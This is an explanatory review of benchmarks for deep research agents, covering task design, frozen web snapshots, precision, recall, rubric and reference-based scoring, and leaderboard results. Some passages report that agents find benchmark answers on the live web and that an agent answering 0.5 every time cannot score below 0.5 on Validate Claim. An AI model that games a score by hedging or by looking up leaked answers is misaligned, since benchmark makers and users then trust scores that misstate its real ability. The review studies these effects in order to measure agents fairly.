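# Benchmarks for deep research agents: web reports, factual accuracy and table analysis

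## What deep research agents do and how a benchmark scores them

A deep research agent is an AI system that takes an open question, searches and reads many sources over many steps, and then writes a report with citations. It is built around a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned to produce text from a very large body of writing. Software around the model lets it run web searches, open pages and sometimes execute code. Java, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Deep Research*, date Google's product to late 2024 and OpenAI's to February 2025, with Perplexity's and xAI's soon after. Anthropic and the Chinese companies Moonshot, ByteDance and Alibaba have since released their own. People use these systems for market analyses, policy briefs and literature surveys that would otherwise take hours. A benchmark for these agents is a fixed set of research tasks and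 a method for scoring the agent's output.

Researchers do not quite agree on what makes research "deep". *Deep Research Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the agents by how they work (reasoning, changing plans and using tools repeatedly) and by their comprehensive final output. Java and colleagues, at Microsoft, consider the long report incidental. They say a question calls for deep research when answering it means processing many pieces of information, and when finding, processing or combining those pieces takes substantial reasoning. They suggest rough thresholds of about 20 paragraph-sized pieces, at least ten searches, and more than ten minutes of an expert's time. Listing every Oscar-winning film that runs 80 to 95 minutes and is based on a book by a woman would qualify, unless a web page already has the list. A benchmark that follows the first definition ought to score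 the report, while one that follows the second can score just the underlying list of findings.

### The research loop

Suppose a manager at a regional grocery chain asks a deep research agent whether the chain should expand home delivery. The agent first plans by splitting the question into smaller ones: what a delivered order costs, how many customers want delivery, what rivals are doing, and whether customer pick-up would work as well. The survey *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes plans whose parts can run in parallel from plans in which each step depends on the last. The agent can look up drivers' wages and rivals' fees in any order, but it cannot compare contractors' prices until it knows which contractors serve the region.

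Next, the agent turns each sub-question into search queries. *Deep Research*, another survey (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), treats this as a separate stage because each query has to be specific enough to find relevant pages, and the set of queries broad enough to cover the topic. A search returns a ranked list of titles, addresses and short snippets, and the agent picks pages from the list to read. Much of the difficulty here is judgment. *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent looking for a single number will often find several that look credible but are out of date or use a slightly different definition. For example, "cost per delivery" might or might not include the wages of the staff who pick the goods off the shelves.

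What the agent finds changes what it does next. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) formalises this with a research state, which contains the agent's current plan, the evidence so far and its working notes. At each step, the agent chooses an action (plan, search, read, analyse or synthesise), and the result updates the state. The agent writes the report from the final state, so a fact that it read at step 5 but lost by step 40 can appear in the report only by chance.

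The agent has to decide when to stop searching, and nothing on the web marks that point. An agent that finds a good dataset early still has reason to continue, because only more searching can show whether a better one exists. An agent compiling a list may not be able to tell when it is complete, because for some lists nobody knows the full length in advance. After searching, the agent selects evidence, reconciles conflicting sources, organizes the material and adds citations as it writes the report.

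This loop separates deep research from plain retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches some documents through a fixed procedure and answers from them. *Deep search*, the hunt for one particular fact, uses the loop too. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) model both kinds of agent with the same three tools: search, fetch a page and stop. The two kinds differ in what they produce. A deep search agent might be asked for the year in which the chain's largest rival opened its first delivery warehouse. Test designers want such a task to have one short answer that stays the same over time, is hard to find by direct search and is easy to verify, as *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a set of Korean search questions, illustrates.

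The term "deep research agent" is used loosely, though. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) tests its agents on BrowseComp, a collection of short-answer questions, and *BrowseComp-Plus* also calls the systems it tests deep research agents. A headline score for a "deep research agent" may therefore come from a test that doesn't ask for a report. *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026) more usefully describes a spectrum from a single web search through deep search to deep research.

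### Tasks, sources and scoring

Every benchmark specifies the task, the sources the agent may use, and the scoring method. *RubricAtlas* (2026), for example, gives Chinese-language report tasks to ten language models. All ten run inside the same software, search through Google and read pages with the same tool. The instructions set an information cutoff of 9 October 2026, require sources that a reader can look up, and forbid the agent to use other institutions' research conclusions as evidence, presumably so that it cannot borrow a finished analysis. Two LLM judges without web access then assess the reports.

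Small choices in such a setup can change the scores. In *RubricAtlas*, another model extracts the relevant passages from each page before the agent sees them, and the experiment does not isolate that model's effect. The score therefore reflects the combination of model, search tool and page reader. The wording of the task also matters. Bosse and colleagues instruct their agents in a few plain sentences because, they say, real users do the same, and they warn that fuller instructions might produce significantly better work.

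### Why an open report is hard to score

The grocery question has no single right answer. Two competent consultants could study the same chain and disagree because they weigh short-term losses against market share differently or expect different fuel prices. In *DeepResearch Bench*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) consider it almost impossible to establish a definitive answer to a complex research question. A scorer therefore cannot simply compare the report's conclusion with an answer key.

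A scorer can't easily check everything in a report. According to *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), one report may contain hundreds of claims, and verifying a single claim can take hours. Even at ten minutes each, 200 claims would take more than 33 hours. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed and Banerjee, 2026) attributes the effort to tracing: an agent writes the report in minutes, but a careful reader then has to work out which passage supports which sentence and what the agent left out.

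The web also changes over time. Pages disappear, figures go out of date, and somebody may publish an article that answers the question outright, making a hard task easy. Commercial search engines also revise their rankings, so two agents tested a month apart may find different evidence. One remedy is a frozen web, a stored set of pages that every agent searches. Bosse and colleagues built one by collecting thousands of pages for each type of task. *DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) instead uses existing collections, which include about 87 million English pages from 2022. It also serves the stored text of any page that a report cites, in case the live version has since changed.

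Freezing web pages limits what a benchmark can test. Pages from 2022 contain nothing about delivery wages in 2026. Commercial products also use their own search, so Bosse and colleagues could not connect them to the stored pages and had to test them on the live web. Java and colleagues use the live web, which they consider more realistic, and plan to replace their questions from time to time.

### Precision, recall, judges and rubrics

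When a task has a list of correct items, the benchmark calculates a score by comparing the agent's answer with that list. Suppose the task is to name the grocery chains that have closed a home delivery service since 2022, and the answer key lists eight. An agent returns ten names, six of which are in the key.

- *Recall* is the share of the key that the agent found: 6 / 8 = 0.75.
- *Precision* is the share of the agent's items that are correct: 6 / 10 = 0.60.
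- *F1* combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 = 0.67.

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, which is the reason for using it. An agent that returned 100 names, including all eight correct ones, would have a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.08. The ordinary average of those is 0.54, but the F1 score is 0.15.

Precision makes sense only if the answer key is complete. If one of the four "wrong" names did close its service and the benchmark's makers missed it, the agent loses marks for a correct answer. Where no complete list exists, Bosse and colleagues often score only recall and cap the number of items an agent may return, so that it cannot score well by listing everything. A task might allow 15 items and require that the three most important be among them.

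Free text can't be scored reliably by comparing strings, because "MIT" and "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" would count as different answers. An alternative is an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores another system's output against instructions or criteria. In *DeepRubric* (2026), a method for training research agents, the judge receives the question, the report and one criterion, and returns a whole number from 0 to 4, which the scorer divides by 4. A report that earns a 3 on "compares the cost of own vans with that of a contractor" gets 0.75 for that criterion.

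A *rubric* is the list of such criteria for one task. In *LifeSearch* (2026), each criterion has a weight, the judge marks it pass or fail, and the score is the weight of the criteria passed divided by the total weight. Suppose the grocery rubric has three criteria: the report states what a delivered order costs (weight 5), it compares own vans with a contractor (weight 3), and it gives a recommendation with conditions (weight 2). A report that passes the first and last scores (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.70. With partial credit, a 2 out of 4 on the comparison would add half its weight and raise the score to 8.5 / 10 = 0.85. *LifeSearch* averages the task scores, counting every task equally regardless of how many criteria it has. If the agent scored 0.50 on a second task with forty criteria, its overall score under the pass-or-fail rule would be 0.60.

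Rubrics make an open question scorable by having someone decide in advance which criteria a report will be judged on. The drawback is that the score ignores anything the criteria don't cover. For example, a pending law on drivers' employment status might decide the whole matter, but a report gets no credit for finding it unless a criterion mentions it. A report also loses no points for a false statement that falls outside the criteria.

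### Three families of benchmark

*DRBench* (2025), a benchmark from the software company ServiceNow, sorts earlier work into three groups that cover synthesis from the web alone, factual accuracy of reports, and analysis of tables. It considers all three too narrow. The labels are approximate, but they help show what the grocery manager can and cannot conclude from a score.

*Synthesis from the web alone* would test whether the agent can find and combine public evidence. Some of these benchmarks split the work into smaller tasks with known answers. Bosse and colleagues' categories include finding a number, deriving one from several sources, estimating the probability that a claim is true, and gathering the key evidence on a topic. For the grocery chain, the tasks might be to find the average cost of a delivered order or to estimate the probability that most delivery services lose money. Other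 benchmarks, such as Du and colleagues', score a whole report on its coverage, depth and readability. Neither kind uses the chain's own order records, which may well settle the question. The same national cost figures could favour expansion for a chain with closely spaced city stores and rule it out for a rural one.

*Factual accuracy* benchmarks check the statements in a finished report. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) splits a report into parts, extracts statements about numbers, dates, places, people and the like, and has an agent search for evidence and label each statement right, wrong or unknown. If the grocery report wrongly put online orders at 12 percent of sales in the region, this check would catch the error. *DRBench* cites Ning and colleagues' *DeepResearchGym* as its example of this family, but that benchmark also scores coverage and writing, and its factual check tests whether the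 cited page supports the statement, which it can do even if the page is wrong. Factual accuracy scores don't reflect relevance or omissions, so a report with fifty accurate sentences about leasing vans would score well even if it never addressed whether customers want delivery.

*Insight from tables* tasks don't use the web. In Sahu, Puri and colleagues' *InsightBench* (2024), the agent receives a table of 500 made-up business records and a broad goal, and it has to choose its own questions, write code to answer them and summarise what it finds. The makers planted trends in the data, so they know what a good analyst should discover. In a grocery version, the table might have one row per order and contain a steady rise in the cost of orders from suburban stores. The agent's goal would be to explain why delivery earns less than it used to.

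Sahu and colleagues sort insights into four types, and each has a counterpart here:

- *descriptive*: the cost per order has risen;
- *diagnostic*: the suburban stores account for the rise;
- *predictive*: delivery will run at a loss by spring;
- *prescriptive*: the chain should shorten its delivery radius.

The table analysis tasks don't involve competitors, regulations or anything else outside the table. The agent also earns no credit for finding a real pattern that nobody planted in the data. None of the three families requires the agent to compare the chain's own records with what the rest of the market is doing, which is roughly what the manager wanted to know.

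Four benchmarks in this field have nearly identical names, and two of the names differ only by a space. The newest is DeepResearch Bench II. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) takes some of its rubrics from this benchmark.

| Name | Makers | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Research Bench | Bosse and colleagues, at the company FutureSearch | 89 web research tasks with answers that people worked out |
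| DeepResearch Bench | Du and colleagues, at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) and MetastoneTechnology | 100 report-writing tasks in Chinese and English |
| DeepResearch Bench II | Li and colleagues | Research tasks with human-annotated rubrics |
| DRBench | ServiceNow, with several Canadian universities and institutes | 100 company research tasks that draw on private files and the web |

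## Web research tasks with known answers

FutureSearch, a company that sells AI-assisted research and forecasting, tests agents on the smaller tasks that go into a research report so that it doesn't have to score an open-ended report. Bosse and colleagues introduced the company's Deep Research Bench in May 2025 with 89 tasks of eight types. About 40 percent came from FutureSearch's work for clients. Another 25 percent asked agents to reproduce research already on the web, such as analyses by Deloitte, with the original page blocked. The team invented the rest. FutureSearch published only eight sample tasks to keep the others from leaking.

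### The eight task types

| Task type | Tasks in 2025 | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find Number | 18 | Total US recalls of medical devices in risk class II | 1 if the number is right, an excerpt supports it and the source is at least as reliable as the key's; otherwise 0 |
| Derive Number | 10 | Accounts of chess masters and grandmasters that chess.com closed in 2024 | 1 if the number is right or, on some tasks, within a reasonable range; otherwise 0 |
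| Find Original Source | 11 | Where a statistic about phishing clicks first appeared | 1 if the address is on a list of acceptable ones; otherwise 0 |
| Find Dataset | 12 | Yearly numbers of US stock market launches since 1980 | Recall of the required datasets |
| Gather Evidence | 9 | How difficult the problems in a mathematics benchmark are | Recall of a minimal list of evidence |
| Populate Reference Class | 10 | Working satellites hit by accidental high-speed collisions | F1, or recall alone |
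| Compile Dataset | 7 | US software developer jobs for each year from 2019 to 2023 | F1 over the rows, or recall alone |
| Validate Claim | 12 | The probability that a typical ChatGPT query uses at least ten times the energy of a Google search | Closeness to the human analysts' probability |

The first three types give no partial credit. An agent that takes the right number from a social media post gets 0 on Find Number if the answer key's source is a government database. Derive Number is harder because errors compound. If a calculation needs four figures and an agent finds each correctly 80 percent of the time, it will have all four right 0.8⁴ ≈ 41 percent of the time, so a good researcher looks for a formula with fewer inputs. Populate Reference Class can take a person hours or days.

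Validate Claim has no established answer to compare with, so the human analysts' probability serves as the key:

score = 1 − |agent − human| / max(human, 1 − human)

The denominator is the largest possible difference between an answer and the analysts' figure. If the analysts put a claim at 0.2 and the agent puts it at 0.5, the difference is 0.3. The largest possible difference is 0.8, so the score is 1 − 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.625.

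Suppose the claim is true, and a better agent finds strong evidence for it and answers 0.9. Its score is 1 − 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.125. An agent that repeated the analysts' mistake and answered 0.2 would score 1. Bosse and colleagues acknowledge that a superhuman agent could lose points this way, but they accept this so that they can include questions whose true answer nobody knows for certain.

An agent can also avoid low scores by hedging. If it answers 0.5 every time, it can never score below 0.5, whatever the analysts think. This may help explain why models without any tools averaged 0.61 on Validate Claim in a control experiment, against 0.62 for agents searching the live web. Bosse and colleagues suggest that the models remembered the topics or were good at guessing which claims are plausible. Either way, Validate Claim scores are weak evidence of research skill. Derive Number and Gather Evidence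 scores are much better evidence, because models without tools could hardly answer those tasks at all.

### How RetroSearch freezes the web

FutureSearch fills its frozen web, RetroSearch, using a program that searches for background on each task's topic, uses the results to generate more specific searches, and repeats the process. For a task about major cybersecurity incidents, it would search for ransomware attacks, data breaches and annual security reports. The median number of pages stored per task ranges from about 10,000 for Validate Claim to 111,000 for Gather Evidence. The team didn't use an agent to collect the pages because one that worked like the agents being tested might have biased the collection.

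When an agent sends a query, RetroSearch takes five steps:

1. It runs the query on live Google through a commercial service.
2. It looks up each result in its own store and in other web archives.
3. It removes the results for which it has no stored copy.
4. A small language model writes a new snippet for each remaining page from the stored text.
5. It returns the list in Google's usual format, and the agent reads the stored pages.

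RetroSearch therefore freezes the pages but not their ranking. Bosse and colleagues assume that the live ranking has little effect, though they had not yet tested this. The effect could grow with time, since an agent can't find a stored page through search once Google stops listing it.

To test whether the frozen web was a fair substitute for the live one, the team ran eleven models on both within two months. Nine scored lower on the frozen web, and the average drop across all eleven was about 0.03. OpenAI's o3 fell from 0.51 to 0.46, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking fell from 0.48 to 0.39. The rankings changed less, with the same five models in the top five places and the same three in the bottom three on both versions. RetroSearch seems good enough for comparing models, but it probably understates how well most of them would do on the live web.

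Missing pages are one likely reason for the lower scores, though gaps in the store can also make a task easier. Bosse and colleagues point out that the pages leading to the right answer are easy to predict and store, unlike the many that lead to wrong answers. An agent using RetroSearch may therefore find fewer misleading pages than it would in normal use.

### Scores in 2025 and on the current board

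In May 2025, o3 had the best score on the live web, at 0.51. GPT-4 Turbo, a model from the previous year, scored 0.27. Bosse and colleagues guessed that even a perfect agent would score only about 0.8, because some answer keys involve subjective judgment or contain errors, and the LLM judges make mistakes. They thought a smart generalist with plenty of time would also score about 0.8, so they estimated that models had closed about 45 percent of the gap between GPT-4 Turbo and such a person in a year: (0.51 − 0.27) / (0.80 − 0.27) = 0.45. This estimate depends heavily on the guessed ceiling, and would be 38 percent if the ceiling were 0.9 or 56 percent if it were 0.7.

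The benchmark has since grown to 169 tasks. These are some of the scores that FutureSearch lists on its board, last updated on 10 June 2026, with the effort setting of each model in brackets:

| Model | Score | Cost | Estimated runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (high) | 0.553 | $0.53 | 183 s |
| GPT-5.5 (high) | 0.540 | $0.36 | 231 s |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (medium) | 0.532 | $0.36 | 119 s |
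| Claude Opus 4.6 (low) | 0.514 | $0.24 | 73 s |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (high) | 0.502 | $0.35 | 121 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash (low) | 0.498 | $0.10 | 96 s |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (low) | 0.493 | $0.24 | 118 s |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (medium) | 0.474 | $0.29 | 106 s |
| o3 | 0.452 | $0.12 | 173 s |

The rise from 0.51 to 0.553 is not a reliable measure of a year's progress. The task set has nearly doubled, and the new tasks may be easier or harder than the old ones. The 0.51 also came from the live web, whereas the current board uses RetroSearch. A better comparison is between the current board's figures for o3 and Opus 4.6, which differ by 0.10. The old ceiling of 0.8 may not apply to the new tasks either.

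More surprisingly, Opus 4.8 scores below the older Opus 4.6. This may be partly because it did less work. At high effort, it cost about a third less and took about a third less time than Opus 4.6, and scored 0.051 lower. The gap shrinks to 0.030 when Opus 4.8 at high effort is compared with Opus 4.6 at medium effort, which cost about the same. But less work can't fully explain the gap, because at low effort Opus 4.8 cost the same as Opus 4.6 and took longer, yet still scored 0.021 lower.

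Chance may account for some of the rest. FutureSearch gives no error bars for this board, but if scores on single tasks have a standard deviation of about 0.4, which is plausible when many of them are 0 or 1, the average of 169 tasks has a standard error of about 0.03. Opus 4.8 also did worse at medium effort than at low, which suggests that differences of 0.02 don't mean much. But it trailed Opus 4.6 at all three settings.

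How FutureSearch runs the agents could also affect the scores. In 2025, its team read agent traces and found that models given brief instructions often stopped at the first acceptable answer. A newer model might accept a weaker answer under the same instructions, or work less well with the surrounding software. The scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations or establish that Opus 4.8 is a worse researcher in general. The leaderboard also lacks newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

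### Separating search from reasoning

An agent may fail one of FutureSearch's tasks because the model searched for the wrong thing or because the search engine ranked the right page too low. *BrowseComp-Plus* separates these two causes. Every agent searches the same fixed collection of documents, and researchers can swap the *retriever*, the program that picks documents in response to a query.

The questions come from BrowseComp, OpenAI's set of 1,266 short-answer puzzles. In one, the agent must find the title of a publication about culture, science and cooking, given a few facts about its three authors. To build the document collection, the makers gave o3 each question and its answer and asked it for web pages that supported every clue. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking and supplementing those pages, after which 830 questions remained. For each question, the makers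 also ran about seven simpler searches and added the results, so that the agent would have to pick the useful documents from many similar ones. The collection contains 100,195 documents, with about six pieces of evidence per question.

Accuracy depended heavily on the retriever. GPT-5 answered 55.9 percent of the questions correctly with BM25, a decades-old method that matches words, and 70.1 percent with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a neural network that compares meanings. Claude Opus 4 rose from 15.5 to 36.1 percent with the same change. When the researchers gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents, it answered 93.5 percent correctly, compared with 35.4 percent when it had to find them with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. GPT-4.1 evidently had more trouble finding the evidence than understanding it.

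A task can also be easier on a fixed collection than on the live web. GPT-5 scored 59.9 percent with Google's search, about ten points less than with the better retriever on the fixed collection. The collection has a hundred thousand documents gathered around 830 questions, so there is far less to search through than on the web. It may also favour pages that o3 finds easily, because o3 proposed the first set.

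The leaderboard data from Tevatron, a retrieval software project, run to February 2026. The highest score is 80.0 percent, for GPT-5-mini with a search system called openJiuwen. Both the model and the search system differ from those in the other entries, so we can't tell which of them helped. The next entry is easier to interpret because an earlier run used the same model and retriever. GPT-5 scored 78.4 percent in software from a team called Agentica, compared with 74.1 percent in the earlier run, and made more than twice as many searches.

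Small differences between entries on Tevatron's *BrowseComp-Plus Leaderboard* should be read with care, because its judge has changed from GPT-4.1 to Qwen3-32B. The same GPT-5 answers score 70.1 percent with the old judge and 71.7 percent with the new one. Scores are higher on the original BrowseComp, which uses the live web. Steel.dev, a site that tracks agent benchmarks, lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 92.2 percent in July 2026. But the top BrowseComp-Plus entries use models from 2025, so the gap doesn't show that its fixed collection is harder.

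### Complete lists of answers

Many research questions need a complete list instead of a single fact. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) contains 900 tasks in 17 fields, most of which require agents to search the live web and combine what they find. One task is to list every country with one to two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85 percent, according to World Bank data for 2023. Naming the source and year keeps the answer from changing. Three reviewers researched each question without seeing the answer key, and the benchmark's makers then resolved any disagreements.

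The main score is F1, but the benchmark also sorts the answers into four groups:

- *fully correct*: exactly the items in the key;
- *partially correct*: some of the items but not all;
- *correct with extraneous answers*: all the items, plus at least one wrong one;
- *fully incorrect*: none of the items.

The groups separate errors that can produce the same F1 score. Suppose the answer key has ten countries. An agent that lists nine of them and nothing else has an F1 of 0.95, as does an agent that lists all ten plus one wrong country. Neither answer is fully correct, because the first agent stopped too early and the second stopped too late.

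In the first results, published in January 2026, Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent had an F1 of 81.9 but was fully correct on only 66.1 percent of tasks. GPT-5 Pro had an F1 of 79.0 and was fully correct on 65.2 percent. About 10 percent of the Gemini agent's answers contained everything in the answer key plus something wrong, and about 14 percent were incomplete. Gupta and colleagues call this gap between nearly right and exactly right the "last mile problem".

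Scores have risen quickly since then. LLM Stats lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 0.931 in June 2026, and LLM Reference's *DeepSearchQA* page gives Moonshot's Kimi K3 an F1 of 95.0 in July. Scores are lower when only fully correct answers count. In Parallel's *Best deep research APIs in 2026* (2026), products from five vendors were fully correct on 65 to 86 percent of a fixed set of 100 questions. Parallel's own product came first, one question ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. Its cheapest version scored 76 percent at $5 per thousand questions, while the version that scored 86 percent cost $1,200 per thousand.

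In August 2026 OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, held the model fixed and varied the search engine and the number of searches allowed. The best combination, Claude Opus 5 with Parallel's search engine, scored 77.0 percent. This is not directly comparable with Kimi K3's F1 score, which is 18 points higher, because F1 gives credit for incomplete lists and the two tests used different software and search limits.

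### Leaked and remembered answers

Agents that search the live web can sometimes find the benchmark they are being tested on. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of this contamination. A search may return the benchmark's own files or an exam website, a page containing the text of the question, or a page containing both the question and its answer. The researchers looked for all three while Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch agent answered six sets of medical questions.

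The problem was worst on MedMCQA, an older set based on medical entrance exams. For nearly a quarter of the questions, the agent opened a page containing the answer. When it found the answer but no separate leak of the question's context, it was right 97.5 percent of the time. When its searches only returned suspicious web addresses, it was right 84.4 percent of the time. Commercial systems have the same problem. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from another medical set.

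Even so, Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks raised overall scores by at most 4 percent. This is smaller than the number of leaks might suggest, partly because the agent would have answered many of those questions correctly anyway. They assume that questions with and without leaks are equally hard, which may not be true. Exam questions are also unusually likely to leak because revision sites and forums copy them freely, so FutureSearch's mostly unpublished tasks should leak less.

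A frozen web excludes answers posted after the snapshot, and its makers can search it for leaked answers and remove them. It doesn't address answers that a model learned in training. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested models on BrowseComp without tools, allowing four attempts at each question. MiniMax M2.5 got 44.5 percent of the questions right on at least one attempt, and five other models scored between about 20 and 26 percent.

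The researchers then gave six models access to the BrowseComp-Plus collection with all the supporting documents removed. Average accuracy fell from 26.1 percent without search to 6.2 percent with it. *LiveBrowseComp* interprets this to mean that agents use search mainly to confirm what they already suspect, and struggle when they can't. The query records partly support this, since more than half of the queries were based on the model's own ideas and not on anything it had retrieved. But some of the drop may reflect reasonable caution, because an agent that can't find evidence for a remembered answer may be right to withhold it, especially if a user is going to rely on the report.

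*LiveBrowseComp* reduces reliance on memory with 335 new questions about obscure facts from the 90 days before it was built. Every model scored below 2 percent without tools, and with search they scored 25 to 40 points less than on BrowseComp. People needed similar effort on both, so harder questions probably don't explain the drop. However, models trained later may know the answers. Bosse and colleagues expect the same problem with RetroSearch and plan to make new snapshots periodically. Avoiding both leaks and memorized answers therefore requires fresh questions as well as stored pages, which makes long-term comparisons harder.

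### Beyond the answer key

Correct answers are fairly solid evidence that an agent can find a specific fact, trace it to its source or complete a list, but weaker evidence of how the agent did so. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can reach the right list by luck, and *BrowseComp-Plus* found that agents often failed to cite useful documents they had retrieved. Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B each retrieved about half of the evidence, but gpt-oss answered more questions correctly, while Opus cited more of the evidence.

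Some tasks partly test whether an agent can select and weigh evidence. Gather Evidence requires the agent to pick out the most important items, and Validate Claim requires it to turn conflicting evidence into a probability, but both scores measure agreement with the people who wrote the answer key. DeepSearchQA avoids such judgments by requiring objectively verifiable items, but it counts each item equally, regardless of how much it would matter to a reader.

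Tasks with known answers hardly test writing. In FutureSearch's 2025 tests, ChatGPT with o3 and web search outscored OpenAI's Deep Research. Bosse and colleagues ran each product only once per task, so the order is uncertain. They suggest that people who preferred Deep Research may have wanted a longer report on an unfamiliar subject, which these tasks don't reward.

That treatment may matter most to the grocery manager. Two agents could get perfect scores for finding the same eight chains that closed their delivery services. One might explain that six served mostly rural areas, so their experience may not apply to a city chain, while the other might present all eight as a warning against expansion.

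## Reports scored against existing reports and papers

Some benchmarks score how well an agent explains its findings by comparing its report with a *reference report*, an existing text on the same task. USTC's DeepResearch Bench uses reports by another AI agent, while ReportBench and DeepScholar-Bench use papers by researchers.

### How user queries shaped DeepResearch Bench

Du and colleagues started with 96,147 anonymised queries that people had sent to a chatbot with web search. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, picked out the 44,019 that called for several rounds of searching, some analysis and a report, and sorted them into 22 topics. Science and technology came up most often, along with business and finance. The team divided 100 tasks, 50 in Chinese and 50 in English, among the topics in the same proportions.

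The queries determined only the mix of topics. Experts with doctorates or more than five years' experience wrote the tasks, which were meant to test the agents' limits. The topics therefore reflect what people ask about, but the tasks are probably harder and more carefully worded than a typical query. The benchmark has fewer than five tasks per topic on average, so a score on a single topic means little. For example, every model scored below its own average on the Chinese transport tasks, and Du and colleagues attribute this to harder questions.

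### How RACE turns a comparison into a score

The scoring method is called RACE, short for Reference-based Adaptive Criteria-driven Evaluation. It has five steps:

1. *Cleaning.* A language model removes the citations and reference list from the report, because long or complicated citations can distort the judge's scores.
2. *Weights.* The LLM judge reads the task and divides a total weight of 1 among four dimensions: comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability. It does this several times, and RACE averages the results.
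3. *Criteria.* The judge writes a list of criteria for each dimension, specific to the task, with weights that add up to 1.
4. *Scoring.* The judge reads the new report and the reference report together and gives each a score from 0 to 10 on every criterion.
5. *Ratio.* RACE calculates a weighted total for each report and divides the new report's total by the sum of the two.

Because of the cleaning step, RACE can't take the quality of the citations into account. A companion method, FACT, checks those separately.

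The instructions for the judge include a sample task about whether to invest in suburban charging stations for electric cars, with weights of 0.30, 0.35, 0.20 and 0.15. The grocery manager's question is also about whether to invest, so suppose the judge gives it the same weights:

| Dimension | Weight | New report | Reference report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.30 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Insight | 0.35 | 8.0 | 7.5 |
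| Instruction following | 0.20 | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| Readability | 0.15 | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| Weighted total | 1.00 | 8.0 | 7.5 |

The final score is

target / (target + reference) = 8.0 / (8.0 + 7.5) = 0.516

A score of 0.5 means that the judge rated the two reports equally, whether they are excellent, with totals of 9, or poor, with totals of 3. A report whose total is twice its reference's gets only 2 / (2 + 1) = 0.667.

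Dividing a RACE score *s* by 1 − *s* gives the ratio of the new report's total to the reference's. A score of 0.516 gives 1.07, so the new report's total is 7 percent higher. The leaderboard multiplies scores by 100, and near 50 each point corresponds to a difference of about 4 percent between the totals. The judge can't give more than 10, so RACE scores also have a ceiling. Against a reference with a total of 7.5, a perfect report would get 10 / 17.5 = 0.571.

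Du and colleagues use this indirect scale because the judge gave almost every report a high score when it assessed them one at a time. It distinguished between reports better when it assessed two together.

### The 2025 scores

Du and colleagues collected the first set of reports in April and May 2025. The last column below converts the overall score into a ratio to the reference, which is approximate because the published scores are averages over 100 tasks.

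| System | Overall | Insight | Instruction following | Ratio to reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 48.88 | 48.50 | 49.18 | 0.96 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 46.98 | 45.25 | 49.27 | 0.89 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 42.25 | 39.39 | 46.40 | 0.73 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 40.67 | 37.66 | 45.77 | 0.69 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 40.24 | 35.37 | 46.30 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 33.46 | 25.38 | 42.33 | 0.50 |

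The systems differed much more in insight than in instruction following. Even GPT-4.1 mostly answered the question, but its analysis was much thinner than the reference report's. Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly outscored Grok's research product, possibly because it could search several times before answering. The team limited ordinary models to five searches where the software allowed it, so the gap between them and the research products partly reflects how much each could search.

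### How closely RACE agreed with experts

To test RACE, Du and colleagues asked experts to grade reports by four agents on the 50 Chinese tasks. Three experts graded each report. More than 70 people took part and spent about 225 hours in total.

Four reports on a task make six pairs, so there were 300 pairs. RACE ranked the same report higher as the experts did in 71.33 percent of them. The experts agreed with one another 68.44 percent of the time, and a judge that scored reports without RACE's procedure agreed with the experts 58.89 percent of the time. The three-point difference between RACE and the experts doesn't show that RACE is a better judge than an expert, because it could easily be chance with 300 pairs. RACE was also compared with the average of three experts' scores, which is a steadier target than one expert's opinion.

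The team then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Agreement fell to 66.56 percent without the reference report and to 68.33 percent with one fixed list of criteria for all tasks. Removing all the weights barely changed it, at 71.11 percent. The side-by-side comparison and the task-specific criteria therefore seem to matter much more than the weights.

RACE ranked agents better than it ranked single reports. The four agents' average RACE scores correlated at 0.995 with the experts' averages, but this was an easy test, and the simple judge's scores correlated at 0.989. Within a single task, RACE's correlation averaged 0.60, even after the team dropped 13 tasks on which the experts' scores were too inconsistent.

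### Gemini as author, judge and contestant

The April 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research generated the original reference reports. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the criteria and scored the reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research also ranked first among the agents.

Gemini's score of 48.88 is therefore close to what we would expect from comparing one product's reports with each other, and mainly shows that Gemini was consistent. The other agents could have scored above 50, but none did.

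Using one agent's reports as references doesn't necessarily distort the ranking. The judge compares every agent's report on a task with the same reference, so an unusually strong or weak reference moves all the scores in the same direction. A judge that favoured reports resembling its own writing would distort the ranking. The instructions don't call for this, and they label the two texts only as articles 1 and 2. But the judge might still score a familiar style higher, or write criteria that happen to match what a Gemini report usually covers.

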